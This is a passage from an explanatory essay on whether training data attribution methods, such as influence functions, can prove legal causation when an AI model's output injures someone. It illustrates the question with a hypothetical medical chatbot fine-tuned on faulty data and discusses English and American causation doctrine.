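# Tracing an AI System's Harmful Behaviour to Its Training Data as Proof of Legal Causation

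## Who might be blamed and what a claimant must show

Training data attribution methods estimate how much particular training data changed an AI model's behaviour. Researchers use them to debug and audit models, and lawyers may come to want them as evidence. If a model's output leads to an injury, the injured person may want to prove that a certain dataset was a cause of it, as may a company that has already had to pay compensation. Courts usually approach causation by asking what would have happened without the defendant's wrong. Attribution methods estimate what a model would have done without some of its data, which looks similar. Whether such an estimate can answer the court's question depends on who is suing whom and exactly what the claimant has to prove.

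### The people behind a model

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. *Talkin’ ’Bout AI Generation*, by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, divides the production of such systems into eight stages, from writing the original works to the adjustments developers make before and after release. The article is about copyright, but the stages are the same for any complaint.

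Before a model is trained, a dataset provider gathers text or images, decides what to keep and puts the result into a standard format. The provider is often a different organisation from the one that trains the model. For example, the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on datasets curated by LAION, a non-profit organisation. Lee and colleagues conclude that anyone assessing liability has to consider dataset creators separately from model trainers.

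The model developer then carries out pretraining, a long first round of training on a very large and general body of data. The training algorithm repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. BLOOM, an older open model with 176 billion parameters, took three and a half months to train on 384 processors, at an estimated computing cost of two to five million dollars. That expense is a strong reason not to repeat a pretraining run to settle a lawsuit.

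Fine-tuning continues a model's training, usually on a much smaller and more specialised dataset, and someone with no connection to the original developer can do it. The research group LMSYS Org fine-tuned Meta's published Llama model on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT and released the result as Vicuna, which others could fine-tune in turn. A deployer then puts a model into a product, writes its standing instructions, adds safeguards and chooses the audience. The user types a prompt and gets an output.

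Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes how hard it is to prove how much each company contributed to a user's harm when four separate companies supply the data, pretrain the model, fine-tune it and put it into service. The companies themselves may not know. *Liability in the Age of AI* (Enyo Law, 2026) points out that no one in the chain can see all of it.

In a hypothetical case, a dataset provider sells 50,000 question-and-answer pairs about medicines. About 400 of them wrongly describe ibuprofen and similar painkillers as safe for people who take blood thinners. A clinic software firm buys the set, uses it to fine-tune a large developer's general model, and licenses the resulting health chatbot to a clinic. A patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks the chatbot what to take for a sore knee, and it recommends ibuprofen. The patient takes it for ten days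 and is hospitalised with stomach bleeding.

### The elements of a claim

Claims between companies start with the contract. The software firm can sue the dataset provider for breaking any promise it made about the data. The patient has no contract with either company and has to rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contract.

Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, set out how existing English law applies to harm that nobody intended. They drafted this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which published it in July 2026. The Taskforce is an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology. The statement does not bind the courts, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive. Judges have had little other guidance, since very few cases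 about liability for AI have reached a court, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

Most claimants will rely mainly on negligence. The patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by falling below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of loss. The Taskforce thinks that courts will often hold the developer of a narrowly targeted application liable for foreseeable harm, but will less often hold the developer of a general-purpose model liable for uses it could not have foreseen. By the same reasoning, a provider who sells data expressly as medical questions and answers seems more likely to be liable than one who publishes a scrape of the whole web.

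Under product liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness, only a defect, a loss, and that the defect caused the loss. In England this strict liability comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987. It currently covers AI only inside physical products such as robots, so the patient could probably not use it against a chatbot. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, intends to review this limit. American law is less settled, and Hilbert cites at least one decision, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), that treated an entire chatbot as a product. Whether a dataset could count as a product is a further question. Even under strict liability the claimant must still prove causation, which Ashurst, a law firm commenting on the Taskforce's draft, suspected might be the hardest element to prove in practice.

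In a civil case, the claimant must prove a point on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that it is more likely than not. A claimant can therefore succeed even if the expert's attribution estimate leaves real doubt about whether the chatbot would have answered differently without the faulty pairs.

Causation has two parts. Factual cause concerns whether the defendant's conduct made a difference to the outcome, and courts usually test it by asking whether the loss would have happened "but for" that conduct. The scope of liability, also called legal or proximate cause, concerns which of the many factual causes a defendant should pay for. This second part includes foreseeability and the rule, as stated in Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, that no intervening act may break the chain of causation. If an intruder had rewritten the chatbot's instructions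 the night before, the software firm might escape liability even though its training was one of the factual causes.

Common sense plays a part in these decisions, and may favour whoever is far from the injury. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that when researchers split an AI system into a language model and a tool that acted on the world, ordinary people saw the tool as more of a cause. A dataset provider is further from the injury than either.

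### Two kinds of claimant

The patient may never sue the dataset provider, because suing the clinic is simpler. Hospitals owe patients a duty that they cannot hand over to a contractor. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) discusses the Taskforce's example of a National Health Service trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust is liable and cannot plead that the developer was at fault, but it can seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

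In a contribution claim, the paying party must show that the other would also have been liable to the patient for the same damage. The court then sets the share it finds just, given each party's responsibility. So the clinic, or the software firm if the claim passes down to it, faces the same causation problem as the patient would have, but with better evidence. The patient starts with a screenshot, while the software firm holds the fine-tuned model, the purchased dataset and perhaps a log of the conversation, and can pay an expert to experiment on them.

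Hilbert cautions against using attribution scores to divide liability, for example by treating a dataset credited with 30 per cent of a behaviour as responsible for 30 per cent of the damages. Courts have always divided fault by a rule rather than treating each party's share as a precise probability.

### From data to injury

Because a model comes between the data and the injury, a claimant suing the dataset provider must prove each of three links to establish factual cause.

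One causal link runs from the training data to the model's behaviour. To prove it, the claimant must show that training on the faulty pairs made the chatbot generally more likely, across many possible questions, to recommend ibuprofen to people on blood thinners.

The claimant must also connect that tendency to the output in this incident. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days, because the software usually picks each fragment of text partly at random. The answer also depends on the wording of the patient's question, the clinic's standing instructions and any documents the system looked up. A model with a bad tendency may still have produced this particular answer for some other reason, such as an outdated leaflet among the clinic's own documents. To prove the connection, the claimant needs the version of the model that was running at the time and a record of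 the exchange. Enyo Law advises practitioners to think early about preserving logs and test records.

The last link is between the output and the injury. Evidence from witnesses and doctors is needed to establish whether the patient read the answer and acted on it, or had already opened a packet of ibuprofen before asking. It must also address whether the bleeding would have happened anyway, from the warfarin alone or from an existing ulcer.

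Attribution is relevant to the links from data to behaviour and from behaviour to output. It can estimate how the faulty pairs affect both the chatbot's general error rate and the probability of the exact sentence the patient read. It provides no evidence about what happened in the patient's stomach.

The three links together are also less certain than any one of them. If each is 75 per cent likely and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is only about 42 per cent. Legal scholars have long argued over whether a court should then find for the claimant, since each link meets the civil standard of proof but the whole chain does not. The calculation only illustrates the risk, because the links are seldom independent. A strong enough tendency to give the dangerous answer is itself evidence that the tendency produced the answer this time.

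### The comparison dataset

A claimant must show more than that the data made a difference, because selling data is not itself a wrong. In negligence, the breach must have caused the injury. Robertson (2009) gives a careful four-step version of the but-for inquiry. The court identifies the injury, then the conduct that the claimant calls negligent. It then imagines that conduct corrected just far enough to stop being negligent, with nothing else changed, and asks whether the injury would probably have been avoided.

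Applied to the health chatbot, the third step rules out the most obvious experiment. Deleting all 50,000 pairs and training again gives a world in which the provider sold nothing. A careful provider would still have sold a dataset, with the errors filtered out or put right, and the difference can decide the case. Suppose an expert trains several versions of the chatbot and puts the patient's question to each of them a hundred times:

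| Version of the training data | Dangerous answers in 100 (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| The dataset as sold | 60 |
| No purchased dataset at all | 50 |
| All 400 faulty pairs corrected | 5 |
| The 100 errors that a reasonable check would have caught, removed | 55 |

The provider's errors made almost no difference if the comparison is with no dataset, because the general model had already picked up the bad advice elsewhere. They look decisive if the comparison is with a corrected dataset, because good pairs would have trained the bad advice out. But if reasonable care would have caught only a quarter of the errors, the provider can answer that a careful provider's data would have led to much the same result. Each comparison is computationally valid, but which one counts depends on what the law required the provider to do.

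Some breaches do not correspond to any change in the data, so no retraining experiment on the provider's data can settle whether they caused the harm. If the provider falsely advertised the pairs as checked by doctors, the court has to ask what the software firm would have done had it known the truth. It might have bought from a competitor or tested the chatbot more thoroughly before release. If the complaint is that the software firm did no testing, the court has to ask whether a reasonable test would have exposed the fault.

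### The black-box argument

Well before anyone proposed attribution as evidence, some lawyers doubted that causation could be proved against AI developers at all. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) argued that machine learning would defeat two kinds of causal test. The first, proximate cause, depends on what a reasonable person could foresee, and if even a model's creator cannot foresee what it will do, a reasonable person cannot either. The second kind requires a connection between the wrong and the harm. Bathaee's example was an investor whose AI bought shares in a company that had lied about its research. To recover damages, the investor must show reliance on the lie, but nobody can cross-examine the AI, and it may have given the false information no weight.

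Bathaee saw one way for a claimant to make a case. If an expert could at least roughly rank a model's inputs by importance, and someone had kept a snapshot of the AI, the expert could change the inputs and observe its decisions. Bathaee saw little hope for claimants when the model was more opaque. He rejected both mandatory transparency and general strict liability, and proposed a sliding scale on which liability for an autonomous system would depend largely on how transparent it was and how carefully people had constrained and monitored it.

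Later writers have mostly resisted the conclusion. The Taskforce accepts that opacity can make causation hard to prove, but considers the problems "neither more severe nor different in kind" from those in other fields (quoted by Mishcon de Reya). In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) argued that the difficulty lies in the number of people whose conduct contributes to a harm, rather than in the system being an autonomous black box. The health chatbot supports Kim's view, because although its inner workings are obscure, it is harder to decide which of four companies should answer for it.

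Attribution seems to answer both worries, because it does not require anyone to explain the model's reasoning. A drug trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows how, and an attribution method similarly compares the trained model with an estimate of the same model trained differently. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates, without retraining, how a model's behaviour would have changed if the updates from one stage of training had not occurred, which is close to the question a court would ask. In the paper's experiments, the method identified stages that had taught image classifiers and toxicity detectors misleading shortcuts. Different companies often run different stages, so estimating the effect of each stage comes close to estimating the effect of each defendant.

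Data attribution fits the but-for question less closely than it appears to. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) separates methods that look for training text resembling an output from methods that estimate causal influence, and only the latter address the but-for question. The dataset's faulty pairs might match the chatbot's answer almost word for word even if the model learned the advice from the web. *DataDignity* (2026), which presents a system that ranks documents as likely sources of an output, warns that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim" and offers the system as an aid to human reviewers. These methods also do not address Bathaee's point about foreseeability, since an estimate made after the accident is not evidence of what the provider should have expected before the sale. Even an exact measure of the data's effect cannot divide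 the blame between the provider who sold the 400 faulty pairs and the software firm that trained on them without checking them, because both companies' conduct affected the patient through the same data.

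## How the law decides that something was a cause

The law allows a harm to have more than one cause, so the provider who sold the faulty medical pairs and the software firm that trained on them can both be causes of the patient's bleeding. Courts begin with the but-for test but make exceptions where it would clear everyone who contributed to the harm. Each exception arose from a particular kind of case, such as merging fires or exposure to foundry dust.

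Legal theorists disagree about why causation matters. According to Robertson, economic analysts of tort law want it to promote an efficient use of resources and can largely do without causation. Corrective-justice theorists think a court should right a wrong between an injurer and the person injured, and they need causation to connect the two. On that view, a judge who relaxes the test for causation too far makes one person pay for what another did.

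### The but-for test

Section 26 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* gives the standard American wording of the test: conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its Restatements condense state case law into numbered rules, which courts need not follow but often do.

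In its draft commentary on section 26, the Institute describes a factual cause as a necessary condition of the harm and adds that a harm may have many such causes, innocent or wrongful, known or unknown. The patient in the health chatbot example may have bled only because warfarin and ibuprofen acted together, but the warfarin's role does not excuse whoever was responsible for the ibuprofen.

In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test strictly to a death with several causes. Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, died in 2010 after a binge on several drugs, including heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law sets a 20-year minimum sentence for the dealer if death "results from" the drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told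 the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and the jury convicted Burrage.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction on that count. Justice Scalia explained the ordinary meaning of "results from" with a baseball game. If a team wins 1–0, the victory resulted from its first batter's home run, even though the team also needed good pitching. If it wins 5–2, nobody would say the victory resulted from that home run. Likewise, a poisoner causes the death of a man already weakened by disease if the man would have survived without the poison. The prosecution objected that at least 46 per cent of fatal overdoses in 2010 involved more than one drug. Scalia replied that prosecutors had still proved but-for causation in such cases, and cited examples.

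*Burrage* was a criminal case, so the prosecution had to prove causation beyond reasonable doubt. The same evidence might have been enough in a civil claim. One expert, a state medical examiner, thought Banka's death would have been "very less likely" without the heroin, and a civil jury could take that to mean Banka would probably have lived.

### Merging fires

The but-for test gives an absurd answer when two causes operate together and either would have been enough alone. Lawyers call these multiple sufficient causes. The leading American case is *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, which the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in 1920. Anderson blamed a fire from one of the railway's locomotives for burning his property, but other large fires were sweeping the district at the time. If two such fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone,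 neither passes the but-for test, because the house would have burned without it. The court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage.

The Institute adopted this approach in section 27 of the Restatement. If several acts occur, and each alone would have been a factual cause of the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. A fire that arrives an hour after a house has burned down is therefore not a cause of the loss, even if it would otherwise have destroyed the house.

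The rule is harder to defend if lightning started the other fire. The owner would then have lost the house even if the railway had been careful, so compensation leaves the owner better off than if the railway had been careful. In 1898 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had refused to hold a railway liable when its fire joined a fire for which no known person was responsible. The Minnesota court declined to follow that decision, and Sebok (2024) writes that section 27 firmly adopts the *Anderson* rule. A wrongdoer therefore cannot escape liability by pointing to an innocent cause that was also sufficient. In *Burrage*, the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether the rule applied to the drug statute, since no expert thought that the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

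### Many small contributions

A group of people can also cause harm when none of them did enough to cause it alone. In the Restatement's example, which the Supreme Court later discussed in *Paroline v. United States*, three people independently lean on a parked car at the same moment and push it off a cliff. The force of any two would have been enough, so the car would still have gone over without the third, and none of them is a but-for cause. The simple rule for merging fires does not apply either, because no one person's force was sufficient alone.

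Richard Wright, an American tort scholar, proposed a more general test in 1985, building on earlier work by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. For one of the people leaning on the car, that set could be the person's own push, one other push and the car's position near the edge, which together were just sufficient to move the car. Without the person's push, the other conditions in the set would not have moved it, so the push was a cause. The same reasoning works for each of the other two people.

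Pollution, which was one of Wright's own examples, makes the differences between the tests easy to calculate. Suppose the fish in a river die if factories discharge more than 100 units of waste into it in a day:

| Discharges in one day (invented figures) | Causes under the but-for test | Sufficient alone | Causes under the NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plants, 60 units each | Both | Neither | Both |
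| Two plants, 110 units each | Neither | Both | Both |
| Three plants, 60 units each | None | None | All three |
| One plant, 110 units; another, 5 units | The large plant | The large plant | Both |

The small plant that discharged 5 units is a cause under the NESS test because Wright allowed a large contribution to be split. On their own, 96 of the large plant's units would not have killed the fish, but together with the small plant's 5 they would have. All those units were in the river, so they form a sufficient set in which the 5 units are necessary. Many people would find it odd to blame the small plant, since the large one discharged more than enough to kill the fish.

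The NESS test excludes potential causes that never took effect. In another of Wright's examples, one person poisons the victim's tea, but another shoots the victim dead before the victim drinks it. The poison would have been sufficient for death only if the victim had drunk the tea, so the set of actual conditions is incomplete and the poisoner did not cause the death. Another limit is that the test cannot supply the causal knowledge it relies on. Nobody can identify a sufficient set in the fish example without already knowing that the fish die above 100 units.

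The Restatement's commentary to section 27 has a similar rule for what it calls multiple sufficient causal sets. An influential treatise by Prosser and Keeton reaches much the same result by testing the group first. If the combined conduct was a but-for cause, and testing each person separately would excuse them all, each person's conduct is a cause. The treatise acknowledged in 1984 that no judicial opinion had approved this formula, and Scalia repeated that admission in *Burrage* when he refused to apply the formula.

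### Trivial contributions and substantial factors

A test that makes every small contributor a cause needs a lower limit. Section 36 of the Restatement excludes liability for a trivial contribution to a set of causes that was more than sufficient. The small plant in the table could rely on this exclusion, because its 5 units were trivial beside the other plant's 110. If the large plant had discharged only 98 units, the small plant could not rely on it, because the fish would have lived without the extra 5. Section 36 does not exclude liability for a necessary contribution, however small.

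The Restatement gives no percentage below which a contribution is trivial. The commentary refers to a contribution that "pales by comparison" with the others. That comparison suits one small polluter beside one large one, but it is less useful when all the contributions are small, because none of them pales beside the others. A note to section 27 calls it "obviously untenable" to conclude that none of two dozen small contributions to a sufficient set was a cause.

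For many of these problems, American courts long used a looser test, asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The Institute included this test in its first two Restatements. It began as a way of explaining cases like *Anderson*, but the Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a health law centre at Harvard, notes that it led people to confuse merging fires with claims about exposure to toxic substances. In a fire case, everyone may know that each fire was strong enough to cause the damage on its own, whereas in a toxic exposure case the dispute is often over whether the defendant's substance harmed the claimant at all.

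The word "substantial" also lacks a fixed meaning. Under New Jersey's model instructions, jurors decide whether the defendant's negligence was a cause and then whether it was a substantial factor, meaning that it was not remote, trivial or inconsequential. Bloomberg Law's *Putting the ‘but for’ Back into Concurrent Causation* describes the state's use of the test as "varied and confusing". In *Burrage*, the prosecution proposed a contributing-cause test that it said excluded causes that were too insubstantial, but it could not specify how substantial a cause had to be. Scalia wrote "Who knows" about whether a drug that made death 50, 15 or 5 per cent more likely would qualify.

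The American Law Institute dropped the phrase "substantial factor" from the third Restatement. In 2021 the highest court in Massachusetts agreed that the but-for test was right in most cases, including those with several alleged causes (Garmisa, 2021). Weigand, a Massachusetts lawyer, had also argued against replacing "but for" with "substantial factor" in every case that has more than one cause or defendant. Robertson was more cautious about such reforms, and wrote that a restatement should not lightly discard an established doctrine. A claimant's prospects may therefore depend on which state hears the claim, especially if an expert can show that some data contributed to a result but not that it was necessary.

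### Thousands of contributors

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Paroline v. United States* (2014) concerned a harm with far more contributors than any of these examples. When the victim, who used the name Amy in the litigation, was a child, her uncle abused her and made images of the abuse. Therapy seemed to have helped her recover, but at 17 she learned that the images were circulating online. Thousands of people had copies, including Doyle Paroline, who pleaded guilty to possessing 150 to 300 illegal images, two of which were of her.

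A federal statute required offenders to pay their victims restitution for the full amount of their losses. Amy asked for nearly $3.4 million from Paroline, most of it for lost income and the rest for treatment. She did not know who he was, and both sides agreed that none of her losses came from knowing anything about him. The trial court awarded nothing, because the prosecution had not proved which losses would have been avoided if he had never possessed the images. The appeals court held him liable for all of her losses.

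Five of the nine Supreme Court justices rejected both answers. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, accepted that Paroline was not a but-for cause, since thousands of others would still have viewed the images without him. The rule for merging fires did not fit either, because his possession of two images could not have caused the whole loss. Amy and the government relied instead on the rules for combined conduct, including the example of the car. Kennedy called these rules a kind of legal fiction, because conduct that is neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome does not strictly cause it. But he thought the principle behind them was sound. Without it, a victim could recover nothing just because many people had harmed her instead of one.

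The majority would not apply the principle as broadly as Amy wanted. If every possessor belonged to a sufficient set, each would owe the entire $3.4 million, even though Paroline had no contact with most of the others and played a very minor part. He also had no clear legal means of recovering the others' shares from them. Kennedy compared his role with that of distributors, who might have caused hundreds or thousands of further viewings, and with that of the uncle who made the images.

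The Court therefore ordered an amount that reflected the defendant's "relative role in the causal process" behind the victim's losses. A trial judge should begin with the total loss from the continuing trade in the images. The judge can then consider how many offenders the courts have convicted and how many more they are likely to convict, an estimate of the total number involved, how many of the victim's images the defendant had, and whether the defendant copied or distributed them or had any connection with making them. Kennedy declined to turn these factors into a formula and said the award should be neither severe nor merely token.

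Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the method could produce only arbitrary numbers. Lower courts that awarded Amy less than her full losses had ordered individual offenders to pay between $50 and $530,000. Amy's lawyers put Paroline's share of the people involved at one in 71,000, and an award based on that share would be $47. The Chief Justice would have awarded nothing and left Congress to fix the statute. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting separately, would have made Paroline liable for the full amount, with payment in instalments if necessary. Congress amended the law in 2018, keeping the relative-role approach and setting a minimum of $3,000 for each defendant.

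*Paroline* interprets a criminal restitution statute, so its reach into tort law is uncertain, even though a dataset with thousands of contributors may look like the same problem and attribution scores would be an obvious way to set relative-role awards. Kennedy relied on the statute's aim of making offenders recognise the harm they do, and warned against importing tort law's fictions into criminal restitution without regard to the differences between the two. Those differences also make it hard to apply the *Paroline* solution in tort law. Paroline had already admitted a crime against the victim, whereas someone whose web page ends up in a training dataset has usually done nothing wrong, and playing a small part in a causal process is not enough for liability in negligence.

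### Contribution to damage and increase in risk

English law came to the problem of small contributions through cases about industrial disease. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a Scottish appeal that English courts follow, a foundry worker developed a lung disease from inhaling silica dust. Most of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and there was then no practical way to remove it. Some came from grinding machines whose extraction equipment the employer had negligently failed to keep clear. The worker could not prove that he would have stayed healthy if he had inhaled only the dust from the hammers.

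The House of Lords, then the highest court, held the employer liable because the dust caused by its negligence had made a material contribution to the disease. Any contribution that was more than negligible could be material. The medical evidence was that the disease came from the gradual accumulation of dust, so the dust from the grinders was part of what made the worker ill. Later courts have often divided the damages for diseases that worsen with each dose, but the worker in *Bonnington* received full compensation.

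Proving an increase in risk is easier, because the claimant need not show that the defendant contributed anything to the actual injury. In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), a man who worked in hot brick kilns developed dermatitis after cycling home covered in dust, because his employer had provided no showers. Doctors could say that washing would have reduced the risk, but not that it would have prevented the disease. The House of Lords found for the worker. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), it refused to extend that reasoning to the case of a premature baby who lost his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen. The excess oxygen had added one possible cause to several others, all conditions common in premature babies, and this did not prove that the oxygen had caused his blindness.

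*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) concerned workers who developed mesothelioma after several employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. Greater exposure makes this cancer more likely but not more severe. Scientists could not establish which employer's asbestos had caused a worker's cancer, so no worker could satisfy the but-for test against any employer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for a worker to show that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk.

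The negligent dust in *Bonnington* certainly contributed to the disease, but an employer in *Fairchild* might have contributed nothing to the cancer, so judges have kept the *Fairchild* rule narrow. In 2006 they limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk, though Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within months.

### How the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applies the tests to AI

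In its legal statement of 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that the but-for test is generally flexible enough for AI, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Part of the reason, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), is that in many cases the AI's autonomy has no bearing on what caused the loss. For example, if a clinic ignores a correct warning from its chatbot, a court can ask what would have happened had the staff read it, without needing to know how the chatbot produced it.

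The Taskforce conceded that in other cases nobody may be able to establish the counterfactual. Mandagere (2026) gives two reasons in *You could be liable for not using AI*. The evidence may have been destroyed, tampered with or never collected, or the AI may be too opaque for anyone to explain its output. Enyo Law adds that the reasoning between input and output may not be recoverable afterwards.

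English courts already have a remedy for missing records. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a ship's worker claimed for hearing loss, and the employer had failed to measure the noise on board. The Court of Appeal held that judges should view a claimant's evidence benevolently when the defendant's own breach has made proof difficult. The Taskforce thinks a court may do the same if an application developer should have recorded certain inputs and did not. The rule helps a claimant only against a party that had a duty to keep the records. A court might apply it against the software firm for failing to log the patient's conversation, but probably not against a dataset provider that never operated the chatbot.

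Experiments can supply other missing evidence. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce expects experts to run simulations with different inputs or safeguards and use the results to prove causation on the balance of probabilities. For instance, an expert could put the patient's question to the same chatbot a thousand times with and without the clinic's instructions. Testing the effect of what the chatbot learned is harder, because the expert must retrain the model or estimate what retraining would do.

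The *Fairchild* approach is available only if proof is impossible, not just expensive. Mandagere quotes the Taskforce's suggestion that the "scientific impossibility of showing the correct counterfactual" might persuade a court to treat causation differently. Mills & Reeve go further and see no reason, on the Taskforce's view, why the approach could not apply to AI. But as A&O Shearman note, courts have not yet used it outside personal injury, so a company suing over lost profits would be asking for a new rule. A defendant could also object that AI differs from asbestos, because an engineer with enough money and the original data can often train a second model without one supplier's data, whereas doctors cannot test what would have happened to a worker without one employer's dust. The objection is weaker if the original data or training software no longer exists.

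The Taskforce added material contribution to its analysis after a public consultation in which APIL, an association of lawyers who act for injured people, asked for more detail on causation. During the same period, the Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, said that "it needs to be easier to legally prove what caused AI harm" (CMS, *Who pays when AI causes harm?*, 2026). Mishcon de Reya report that the Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why material contribution could not apply to AI, and that the Supreme Court had recently endorsed material contribution as a general principle.

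The Taskforce's example, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe it, has two waste plants on one river, one run entirely by people and the other using an AI system. Both negligently discharge equal amounts of waste, which together take the pollution above a threshold. The example shows that a plant cannot escape liability just because software made its mistake. It is less convincing as an illustration of the need for a new test. If neither plant's waste would have crossed the threshold alone, each plant was necessary and the but-for test is met. If either plant's waste would have crossed it alone, the case is like that of the merging fires. Mishcon de Reya summarise the doctrine as applying where each contribution is neither necessary nor sufficient, which would require a third plant.

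Lawyers also describe the limits of the doctrine differently. Mandagere confines it to cases with several wrongdoers whose collective conduct was a but-for cause of the damage. Mills & Reeve refer to a harm that "would have occurred in any event", which is consistent with Mandagere only if it means that the harm would have occurred if any one wrongdoer had been absent, not if all of them had been. Both descriptions require several wrongdoers, but in *Bonnington* there was only one, and most of the dust was nobody's fault. Whether the doctrine requires several wrongdoers could decide the health chatbot case. If the general model had learned much of the bad advice from ordinary web pages, the dataset provider might be the only wrongdoer, alongside a large innocent cause.

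Holt (2026), in *Material contribution*, has similar doubts about using these tests for climate change, because judges designed them for smaller problems in a different era. Courts can assess a few sources of dust in one foundry, but they have much less experience of deciding whether one source among millions made more than a negligible contribution.

Even if a claimant proves factual causation, a developer might argue that the AI's unpredictable behaviour broke the chain of causation. The Taskforce compares an autonomous AI with a child, whose actions do not usually break the chain, even when deliberate. In its view, a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. It does not reach the same conclusion about data providers, although it counts them as part of the supply chain.

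The statement is not binding, so it cannot settle whether *Fairchild* or material contribution extends to AI, and the Taskforce cautioned readers not to rely on it in any particular circumstances. Until a judge decides this, a claimant is safest proving that the harm would probably not have happened but for the defendant's breach.

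## What data attribution methods calculate

The leave-one-out effect of a single training example or source is the change in the model's behaviour when an expert trains the model again without that example or source. Most attribution methods estimate this effect, or something close to it, without retraining.

Data attribution methods require the behaviour to be expressed as a number. Researchers often use the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to a particular output, such as the sentence in which the health chatbot recommended ibuprofen. If removing a training example lowers that logarithm by 0.7, the sentence becomes about half as likely. But the chatbot might still give the same advice in other words. An expert can avoid this by counting dangerous answers to many questions. Such a count works well with retraining, but the methods based on calculus need a quantity that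 changes smoothly with the model's parameters.

Retraining a model once for every training example is not feasible. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes training a small language model of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text. One run took 9.9 hours on 80 processors. The data would fill about 49 million passages of 2,048 tokens, so retraining the model without each passage in turn would take about 55,000 years on the same processors.

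*Concept Influence* (2026) places attribution methods on a spectrum between two approaches. One is to retrain the model on a limited number of data subsets and generalise from the results. The other is to train it once and use calculus to estimate the effect of retraining.

### Influence functions

The influence function comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang introduced it to deep learning in 2017. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) gives the standard derivation, which replaces deleting an example with changing its weight very slightly.

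Write θ for the model's parameters and z for a training example. The loss ℓ(z, θ) is a number that measures the model's error on that example. With n examples, training looks for the parameters θ̂ that make the average loss L(θ) as small as possible. Now give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1/n cancels the example's share of the average, which has the same effect as deleting it.

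At the lowest point of a valley the ground is level. The gradient, written ∇, lists the slope in the direction of each parameter, and at the new optimum θ̂(ε) every slope must be zero:

∇L(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H × dθ̂/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, in effect divides by that curvature, so the extra weight on z moves the optimum further in directions where the loss curves less.

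The last step converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the behaviour, f:

df/dε = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

The small T means multiplying the two lists of numbers on either side entry by entry and adding up the products. This expression is the influence of z on f. Multiplying it by −1/n estimates the effect of deleting z.

A model with one parameter shows how the formula works. Suppose the model rates how safe ibuprofen is for people on blood thinners, from 0 to 10. It is trained on five ratings: 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9. The 9 is a mistake. The loss on each example is half the squared difference between the model's rating and the example's. The mean of the five ratings minimises the average loss, so the trained model's rating is 3.

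The behaviour is the rating itself, so its gradient is 1, and the curvature H is also 1. The gradient of the loss on the faulty example is 3 − 9 = −6. The influence is −1 × 1 × (−6) = 6, and multiplying by −1/5 gives an estimated change of −1.2, from 3 to 1.8. Retraining on the other four ratings gives 1.5. The estimated change is too small because deleting one example in five is a large change to the training data. In this model, with n examples, the estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the true effect, so with 50,000 examples it would be almost exact.

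### Where the assumptions fail

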